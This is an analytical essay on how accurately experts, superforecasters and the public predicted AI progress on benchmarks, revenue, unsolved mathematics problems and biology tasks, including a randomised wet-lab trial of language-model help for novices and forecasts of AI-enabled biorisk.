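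In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a larger tournament with 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with a documented record of accurate forecasts on many topics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers four tests of AI: MATH, MMLU, a reading test called QuALITY, and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. On average, superforecasters gave the actual results a 9.7% probability, and experts gave them 24.6%. For the Olympiad gold medal alone, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. But across all 38 questions that had come due, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, such as machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so general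 pessimism about technology doesn't explain their error on AI.

Some forecasters learned from the first surprise. Steinhardt registered personal forecasts for MATH and MMLU in July 2022, after seeing how poorly the contest's forecasts had done (*AI forecasting two years in*, 2023). A year later, the results fell close to the middle of Steinhardt's ranges, at the 41st and 66th percentiles.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

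AI Digest, a website that explains AI to general readers, surveyed people about what would happen in AI during 2025. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering (AI Digest, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). AI Digest found most of them through its newsletter and its posts on X. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the results. Nearly three quarters of the respondents claimed some experience in AI, usually five years or less. The group expected fast progress, with half expecting machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

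| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning research tasks | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real faults in software | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Tasks from professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
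| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

RE-Bench gives 0 for the code a model starts with and 1 for the level that human experts reached. Two rows have two starting scores because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open.

These forecasts were good for a year in which scores changed so much. The largest error was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Based on respondents' written reasons, Epoch AI suggests that some hadn't extended the existing trend, and that others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

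The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect because Epoch AI combined two groups whose errors cancelled. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the o3 announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. In *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, AI Digest notes that o3's score of 24% had passed the first group's median forecast for the end of 2025 before the year began.

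The results are also imperfect measurements. OSWorld's makers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the test at the end of the year differed somewhat from the one people had forecast. The final RE-Bench score, set by Gemini 3 Pro, covers only five of the seven tasks. For FrontierMath, respondents saw OpenAI's own figure for o3, but the final result came from Epoch AI, whose tests of o3 gave at most 18.7%. Given these errors, the difference between 40% and 40.7% is much too small to be meaningful.

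The survey also covered OpenAI's 2023 safety framework, which rated each of the company's models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity level would rise from low to medium, and a 65% chance of the same rise for a model's ability to act autonomously. Both happened. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high, and that happened too. OpenAI dropped the fourth area, persuasion, in April 2025, so nobody could score that forecast.

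The average Brier score of the three median forecasts is (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.12) / 3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, so the respondents' written reasons are more informative. Many thought a model would have to invent a new kind of threat to reach the high level, but the framework also counted meaningful help to people with basic training. Epoch AI notes that experts in a separate biology study underestimated the same kind of help.

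### Why benchmark forecasts did better than real-world ones

Respondents also expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. So even people who expected very fast progress underestimated AI revenue and overestimated public concern about AI.

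Epoch AI's main explanation is that forecasters had weaker data on real-world quantities. The survey gave a starting revenue of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the three companies' true total was about $6.4 billion. The old figure explains only part of the error. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

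A benchmark score also has a ceiling. A forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified can be at most 12 points too low, but a revenue forecast can be too low by any amount. Real-world quantities also depend on what many people decide to do after a capability exists, such as whether customers buy the product and whether voters care more about AI than about prices or immigration.

Points on a test are hard to compare with billions of dollars, but some respondents gave ranges that were meant to have an 80% chance of containing the result. About 81% of the 684 usable ranges for the five benchmarks contained it, compared with about 65% of the 222 for revenue and public concern, and only 58% of those for revenue alone. The respondents were therefore well calibrated about benchmarks on average and overconfident about the other two quantities. However, these ranges cover only seven outcomes, and one unusual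 year for revenue could account for much of the difference.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute chose the members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whereas AI Digest's respondents had volunteered. The panel has answered regular surveys since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. About 60 superforecasters and more than 1,000 members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a US intelligence research agency's tournament on forecasting world events.

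FrontierMath, a collection of several hundred original math problems, gives the clearest comparison between experts and the public. Its problems range from undergraduate to research level, and a computer can check each final answer. In 2025 the median expert expected AI systems to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Fewer than a quarter of the experts expected 90% or more. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, later compared many such forecasts with results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He reports that AI systems scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The experts were closer than the public, but AI systems passed the score they expected for 2030 about four years early.

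In spring 2026 the panel forecast the 80% time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It is the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The best model's horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median forecasts for the end of the year as 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. In under three weeks, the best horizon had risen past the public's year-end forecast and most of the way to the other two.

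Superforecasters did worse than experts on AI in the 2022 tournament, and Todd also finds that they underestimated progress most over the following years. By spring 2026 they seem to have caught up. The median superforecaster predicted that a model would manage eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2037. Over the previous nine months, superforecasters had raised their estimate of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts had. This suggests their earlier errors came partly from following AI less closely.

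Experts also disagreed a lot. Murphy and colleagues estimate that differences between experts account for 51% of the total variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for 49%. The median therefore doesn't show the wide range of forecasts, some of which turned out to be nearly right.

In a widely quoted result, Murphy and colleagues report that the average expert gave "rapid" progress by 2030 a 23% chance. However, the question asked how panel members would judge, in 2030, which of three scenarios best matched the world. A reader of *Introducing LEAP*, a post announcing the panel, objected to presenting the answers as the probability of the scenario itself. Someone might expect rapid progress and still think that most panel members would call it moderate.

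### Logarithmic scales and the older trend

Todd forecast faster progress than most of the panel did, but several of Todd's forecasts were still much too slow. For the end of 2026, Todd forecast scores of 32% on FrontierMath and 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. AI systems had already reached 40% and 53% by the end of 2025. Todd blames two mistakes that other forecasters could easily make too.

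One mistake was to think of progress in percentage points. A rise from 2% to 4% adds two points and a rise from 10% to 20% adds ten, but both are doublings, so they are the same size on a logarithmic scale (ln(4/2) = ln(20/10) ≈ 0.69). If a model's score starts at 2% and doubles every six months, it will reach 32% after two years. A forecaster who sees the first rise to 4% and expects another two points every six months will predict only 10%.

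A score can't keep doubling, because it stops at 100%. Forecasters therefore often use the odds of a correct answer, p/(1 − p), which can keep growing. If the logarithm of the odds rises steadily, the score follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, fast in the middle and slowly again near the top. At low scores the odds are almost the same as the score, so a rise from 2% to 4% still counts as roughly one doubling. On FrontierMath, the odds grew about 33-fold (about five doublings) as the score went from 2% to 40% in roughly a year, and about 24-fold (about four and a half doublings) as it went from 40% to 94% in the next nine months. Measured this way, progress was only a little faster in 2026 than in 2025, although the 2026 gains looked like a sudden leap.

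Todd's other mistake was to expect a partial return to an older, slower trend. AI progress sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster rate would last. Todd often forecast a rate halfway between the two, but the faster trend continued. If a quantity doubles once a year on the old trend and twice a year on the new one, it will grow 4-fold or 16-fold in two years. Someone who assumes three doublings, halfway between the two trends, will predict 8-fold growth, half the true figure if the new trend holds. After four years, the same compromise gives a quarter of the true figure.

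Forecasting between the slower and faster trends was still reasonable in early 2025, because unusually fast growth often slows down and the faster trend had only about a year of data behind it. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and found that later forecasts were more accurate.

### Forecasts that were too fast

On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, forecasts were too high. AI Digest's respondents expected a score of 88% by the end of 2025, and the result was 80.9%. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast 87% for the start of 2026. They fitted a straight line between models' release dates and their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers, and then an S-shaped curve between those ratings and benchmark scores. When they used older models to predict newer ones,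 the typical error was about 9.5 points. They warned that the 87% forecast might be too low because their method ignored recent advances in letting models reason for longer, but it was about 6 points too high.

A third forecast that was too high came from AI 2027, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes AI systems that automate AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. One of its many checkable predictions was a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%. All three errors concern the same benchmark in the same year, so they provide little more evidence than a single error would.

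In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario. For each measurable prediction, they estimated the pace of real progress as a percentage of the pace in the scenario. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%, and in July, with more data, they revised it to about 75%. A year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months in reality at 65%, and 16 months at 75%.

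The predictions varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. AI was also estimated to have sped up AI research less than the scenario assumed, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much it was helping at the start. METR's time horizon grew either on schedule or a third too slowly, depending on whether it is compared with the trajectory they had intended or the one they published, which contained an error.

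Their overall figure depends on how they combined the predictions. They averaged over categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging over individual predictions would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. To their credit, they chose the less flattering figure and explained why. But the choice of averaging method changes the result about as much as five months of new data did. They also judged their own descriptions of events and found most of them to be on schedule, though a critic might have been stricter.

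Although events have moved at 75% of the pace AI 2027 predicted, it is still one of the more accurate predictions from 2025. Todd notes that the scenario described the course of events its authors thought single most likely, which was earlier than their median forecast. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

Forecasters have also overestimated progress outside language and mathematics. According to Planned Obsolescence, games and robotics advanced more slowly than AI researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected, while language and programming advanced faster. In 2019, the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI from Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June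 2023 and found that the forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of relevant publications.

### How the choice of forecasts affects the result

Whether forecasts of AI progress seem too fast or too slow depends partly on which ones someone scores. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, tracks what it calls "the loudest public predictions". By September 2026 it had settled five of its eleven predictions and judged four wrong, all for being too fast. These included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fifth, the Olympiad gold medal, came true. A reader of this list would conclude that people overestimate AI progress, the opposite of what a reader of Todd's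 article would conclude.

Both lists can be accurate. People notice bold predictions, so the best-known ones are more likely to be too fast. Todd mainly scored surveys and panels, whose medians exclude extreme opinions, along with Todd's own forecasts, which had included an argument in 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility. Todd also found the leaders of AI companies somewhat too optimistic. Events they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

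The organisers also choose the questions. AI Digest's survey concentrated on benchmarks related to AI research because the organisers wanted to track the kind of future that AI 2027 describes. Sarma and colleagues point out in their review that AI researchers who answer surveys may also be unusually optimistic about their field. That bias should make survey forecasts overestimate the pace of progress, so it can't explain why they underestimated it in language and mathematics.

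Scoring forecasts before they fall due introduces a further bias. If experts expect 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 and a model scores 94% in 2026, the forecast was clearly too low. But until 2030, nobody could confirm that a forecast was too high. A list of long-range forecasts that events have already settled will therefore consist mostly of underestimates, even if the forecasters had no bias.

The AI Digest survey avoids this problem because all its questions fell due on the same day. Its medians were clearly too low for Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, too high for SWE-bench Verified and public concern, and almost exact for RE-Bench and FrontierMath. That record shows some underestimation, but much less than one would expect from Todd's headline. The 2022 tournament also scored only questions that had fallen due, and its forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks by a large margin.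 Forecasts of very fast progress in 2025 failed too. Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* had 293 forecasters, and the answer was no.

### Forecasts of unsolved mathematics problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians solved one over the next 25 years. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even very sceptical computer scientists would have said the time to panic was when AI solved these problems.

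AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of this rank was about 2054. As Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, each researcher in these surveys gives three pairs of years and probabilities. To calculate the median, AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers and then combines the curves. Both steps involve judgement. A median of 2054 is also compatible with some chance of a much earlier solution.

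Other forecasters expected it sooner, though few expected it in 2026. On Metaculus, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median forecast of December 2035, from only 17 people. That question was stricter, since the AI system had to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal had to publish the proof. In August and September 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the problems. *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median probabilities as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. Todd gave 7% by December 2027.

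The first solution came within a year of that survey closing. On 5 September 2026, AI agents at OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. They proved that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach infinite speed in a finite time. 新智元's *10000个AI分身88小时攻下千禧难题！奥特曼两夜没睡，却不领100万奖金* (2026) describes how OpenAI did it. The company had heard a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the problems, so it tried a model still in training on all those that remained. About 100 agents first solved a related problem for a simpler set of equations. OpenAI then moved its other agents to Navier–Stokes, and about 10,000 of them, working in parallel, found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents had started. Another OpenAI model spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which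 a computer can check every step.

In November, AI systems helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that a computer has verified that proof as well. Both the Riemann and Navier–Stokes proofs are correct. Live Science's *'Predatory behavior': Elite mathematicians clash over OpenAI's 'solution' to million-dollar math problem* covers a dispute among mathematicians about who deserves credit for Navier–Stokes.

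The Clay Institute has not paid either prize. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the money for Navier–Stokes. The rules require at least two years between publication and an award. Because of this rule, many panel members gave low probabilities for 2027 and 2030, so their forecasts were partly about the institute's procedures. The forecasters' error about capability was therefore somewhat smaller than the 10% figure suggests. Anyone asking for a forecast should separate the date of a proof from the date when an institution accepts it.

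Later results make it hard to attribute the single early success to bad luck for the forecasters, though events with a 10% chance do happen. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October 2026. In November, besides the Riemann hypothesis, VentureBeat describes a steady stream of solved conjectures in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. These results aren't independent, because many probably depend on the same improvement in models, but they rule out the idea that AI happened to suit one unusual problem.

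A few people expected something like this. In January 2025 the head of Google DeepMind said that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and would need a year to a year and a half. Panel members with high forecasts often cited this statement as strong evidence. Those with low forecasts mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk, and one quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. A different company succeeded, but the DeepMind head's predicted date was only about two months too early.

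### Known answers and new discoveries

Many forecasters had assumed that success on problems with known answers is weak evidence of an ability to discover something new. Todd held this view, and panel members often expressed it in their written reasons. One mathematician on the panel contrasted the Olympiad, where gifted students spend an afternoon on problems solvable with known techniques, with Millennium problems, which can take up a whole career without success. Others thought discovery needed deep new concepts and that language models, which they saw as matching patterns, would never produce them without a new design.

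Good evidence supported the assumption in 2025. Someone solving a test question can assume that it has an answer and that a few days' work can find it, which helps a lot. FrontierMath checks only the final answer, and Epoch AI found that models sometimes guessed it from an informal argument without proving it. AI systems had solved fewer than 10% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. A panel member who knew the field wrote that models could get new results with known techniques, but only results that top mathematicians would find very easy.

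During 2026, AI models improved at both test problems and open research problems. Early in the year, Scientific American reported, the best public models began producing valid proofs of minor theorems that working mathematicians could use. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points, according to The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026). By September, AI systems had reached 94% on FrontierMath and solved Navier–Stokes. Rising test scores were forecasters' best evidence that discoveries were coming, and those who treated the two as separate discarded it.

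One reason may be that a computer can check a proof without knowing it in advance. One panel member had doubted that companies could train models beyond human level in mathematics, because training requires problems with a reliable reward for success. A proof checker like Lean can provide such a reward even for a problem that nobody has solved. It also lets thousands of agents try different approaches and keep only the steps that pass the check.

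The amount of effort mattered too. Panel members who gave low forecasts often argued from the record of one solution in 25 years, but that record reflects the work of a small number of human specialists. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours add up to about 100 years of continuous work. Daily Baltic puts the cost at $10 million or more, ten times the prize. Forecasting the date would have required predicting a company's decision to spend that much as well as the model's ability.

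Replacing the old assumption with its opposite would be a mistake. Mathematics is unusual because a correct result needs no experiment, and a high score in a subject without proof checkers may be a much weaker sign of coming discoveries. VentureBeat also notes that people still chose the problems and supplied the first strategies. A more direct approach is to test models on unsolved research problems, and Epoch AI has built a benchmark of these called FrontierMath: Open Problems. A model can score on it only by finding something new. Epoch AI discusses the benchmark with the mathematician Daniel Litt in *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*.

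## Biology: expert forecasts, a knowledge test and a laboratory trial

Rising test scores were a good sign that models would soon make discoveries in mathematics, but in biology they have been a poorer guide to how much models help people in practice. Specialists expected models to take years to match leading virologists on a difficult test, but a model did so within months. Forecasters then greatly overestimated how much models would help beginners in a laboratory.

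### A test that a model passed years early

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about troubleshooting virus experiments. A person or model must pick out every true statement from a list to answer correctly. Zhang, Knight and colleagues report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) that experts scored about 22% on average. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any help except colleagues and language models.

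For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. Of the specialists, 78% had a doctorate and 59% had experience of both biosecurity and laboratory research. The survey asked when a model would match the best of five teams of virologists on this test, and most respondents expected it after 2030. OpenAI's o3 matched that team by April 2025, within months of the survey. Models had probably also reached another of the thirteen capabilities described in the survey: good answers to long written questions about biological threats.

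The institute concludes that experts were underestimating current models. Their forecasts may therefore have been wrong partly because they misjudged what models could already do, since virology experts don't necessarily follow each new model. The institute itself learned how models compared with the best team only by running the comparison with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

### A risk forecast that nobody can check yet

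The same people estimated the chance that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median specialist estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the score of the top team of virologists. The generalists gave similar answers. The question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* assumed that a model would reach this score in the first quarter of 2026. A model reached it earlier, so the 1.5% forecast now applies.

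Even at the end of 2028, though, the outcome will be weak evidence of whether the 1.5% forecast was right. The probability of a year without such an epidemic is 98.5% if the forecast is right and 99.7% if the true risk is still 0.3%. Over ten years, those probabilities fall to about 86% and 97%. An epidemic would be stronger evidence, because it is five times as likely at 1.5% as at 0.3%, but investigators might never establish whether a language model was involved. Waiting for decades wouldn't help much either, since both the models and the defences against disease would change.

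The specialists also had very little past evidence to work from. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a 2026 paper on how to set limits for dangerous capabilities, contrasts biology with hacking. Experts on hacking can consult decades of recorded incidents, but the paper puts the number of sophisticated modern biological attacks at effectively zero.

An expert who learned that a model had matched the virologists by early 2026 would also learn that AI was advancing faster than expected, and might raise the estimate partly for that reason. The difference between 0.3% and 1.5% therefore also doesn't measure the danger that the test result adds by itself. The specialists thought precautions could reduce the risk. They estimated it at 1.25% if models enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, but at 0.4% if AI companies also had safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic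 DNA to screen their orders.

### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, tested how much language models help beginners with laboratory work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The 153 participants came from the Boston area, were mostly undergraduates, and had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 could use the internet and language models, and 76 could use only the internet. For eight weeks they worked independently in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 sessions of four hours. They were given goals, but no instructions, for five tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

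The models were the best available at the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without their usual filters for dangerous questions. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was the share of people who completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Five of the 76 people who had only the internet did so (6.6%), compared with four of the 77 who also had language models (5.2%).

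With so few successes, the trial could have missed a fairly large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models might have cut the chance of success by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants can change such a result substantially.

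The result is more informative in percentage points because both success rates were low. A standard calculation from the same counts gives an interval for the models' effect from about 10 points worse to about 7 points better. Models may therefore have doubled a beginner's small chance of success, but they almost certainly didn't raise it by 15 or 20 points.

More people succeeded at some of the individual tasks, and there the group with models was usually slightly ahead.

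| Task | Internet alone | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 7% | 10% |

None of these differences is statistically significant on its own, though the one for growing cells comes close. The group with models also succeeded at that task about six days earlier on average. But more success at growing cells couldn't raise the final count much, because participants also had to assemble the DNA, and fewer than one in five did so in each group.

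Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and found the group with models ahead on 21 of them. That count overstates the evidence, because the same people took the steps in sequence and an early lead tends to carry over. When they combined all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI assistance multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial because the main result was based on so few successes. The analysis therefore deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance.

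### What forecasters had expected

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before they knew the trial's result. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares their median forecasts with what happened. The table also includes the success rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the trial.

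| Who | Internet alone | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| The trial's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The overall forecast for the internet group was reasonable. If each person's true chance of success had been 12%, a group of 76 would still have had five or fewer successes about 9% of the time. The forecast for the group with models was much less accurate. If the true chance had been 27%, four or fewer successes among 77 people would happen about once in a million trials. Even the superforecasters' forecast of 16% is hard to reconcile with the result, since the probability of four or fewer successes would then have been about 0.4%.

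The virologists expected models to add only 10 points, less than the 15 points in the overall medians, but they greatly overestimated how many beginners would succeed without a model. People who do this work every day may forget how hard it is to learn. Biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Parry and colleagues warn that the groups were small and the differences noisy, so the result doesn't show that superforecasters are generally better than virologists at predicting laboratory trials.

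The trial's planners expected success to be fairly common and recruited enough people to detect a large effect. Success turned out to be rare, which made the trial less informative. At the success rate observed among participants without models, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6% to 12% would have required roughly 350 people in each group.

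### How the result changed estimates of risk

Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

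The forecasters cut their forecast of success in the laboratory by about three quarters, but their estimate of the risk by only a third. Before the trial's result, their median forecast of success for people with models was 27%. Afterwards, their median forecast for a repeat of the trial in 2026, with newer models, was 7%.

The smaller change in the risk estimate is defensible because the trial tested beginners working alone, while an outbreak could also start with trained people or an accident in a professional laboratory. The forecasters expected to react more strongly to a different result. Their median risk estimate would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found success rates of 25% with models and 5% without, and to 1.3% if half of the people with models succeeded.

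These answers are also conditional forecasts, here about the forecasters' own opinions, and there is some reason to doubt them. In the institute's earlier study, specialists said the risk would be 1.5% if a model matched the top virologists. Parry and colleagues surveyed their forecasters after o3 had done so, and the median estimate was 0.3%, the same as the earlier group's estimate without the condition. This is only an indirect check, because the two groups were different people and a quarter of the second group gave at least 1%. But a policymaker who had relied on the first study would have expected a much higher figure in the second.

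### Large gains on a computer

A week after the laboratory trial appeared in February 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a study that found a large benefit from using models. They gave beginners eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background answered the shorter questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, with scientific training and programming experience, usually did one longer task each.

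Models raised the beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, somewhat more than a threefold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored about 5% without models and 28% with them, above the experts' 22%.

The models often did better on their own than with a beginner. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49%, while beginners using models scored 25%. The advantage of having a model disappeared on one long virology task, where people scored 58% without models and 53% with them. Zhang and colleagues think models had less to contribute there because everyone had received the key scientific paper for the task. Some participants also lacked part of the instructions, so this comparison is less reliable than the others.

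Both studies can be right because they measured different things. A correct answer completes a task on a computer, but in the laboratory it's only one step towards a physical result, and a later mistake can waste all the earlier work. Even with models, beginners got more than four out of five of Zhang and colleagues' problems wrong, so they were still unreliable despite a large relative improvement. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two studies, calls them complementary and concludes that the intellectual obstacles to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones.

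### Why good test scores gave so little practical help

The commentary's explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that people learn by doing, such as handling cells without contaminating them. Some of the participants' answers support this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a technique is easier to copy from a video than from a written description. During the trial, participants with access to models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped.

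Hong and colleagues suggest that the users' inexperience mattered too. Experts write most of the benchmark questions, using technical language and including the relevant details. A beginner may not know which details to mention, what to ask next or whether an answer is wrong. Even the heaviest users of the models were not clearly more successful at growing cells.

In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task and found that the models had often given bad advice. Part of that task is planning, which a person can do entirely on a computer. In the original count, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials had asked for the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, so a lack of hands-on skill had seemed to be the main obstacle.

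However, many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded, which is 41% of the 29, compared with 21% of the original 56. People who planned well may also have been more careful in the laboratory, so the others might not have done as well with a correct plan. Still, hands-on skill was a smaller obstacle than it first appeared, and the models had failed at something they seemed able to do, based on their test scores.

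Researchers have since built tests that resemble daily laboratory work more closely. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 149 changes that scientists had made to published procedures during real experiments, and asked models to make suitable changes. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 59.2%, and the eight others scored between 34% and 47%. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because older benchmarks used charts and images chosen for publication, which may be clearer than what scientists see every day. In RAND's *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many older benchmark tasks no longer measure progress.

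### Objections to the trial and the case for repeating it

Critics have argued that beginners are the wrong people to test. Someone with partial training knows what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so a model might make that person dangerous long before it helps a beginner. But beginners far outnumber trained biologists, so even a small chance of success for each could matter. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, agrees that the trial directly tested only one kind of threat and wants researchers to start designing trials with experts. Those trials would be harder to run because experts are harder to recruit and success in original research is harder to define.

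The trial's conditions could have biased the result in either direction. Participants couldn't ask other people for help online, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a photograph, so a determined person with more practice might have done better. But Active Site supplied the laboratory and all the materials, which someone working in secret would have to find. According to the METR article, nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate what models can do in the real world.

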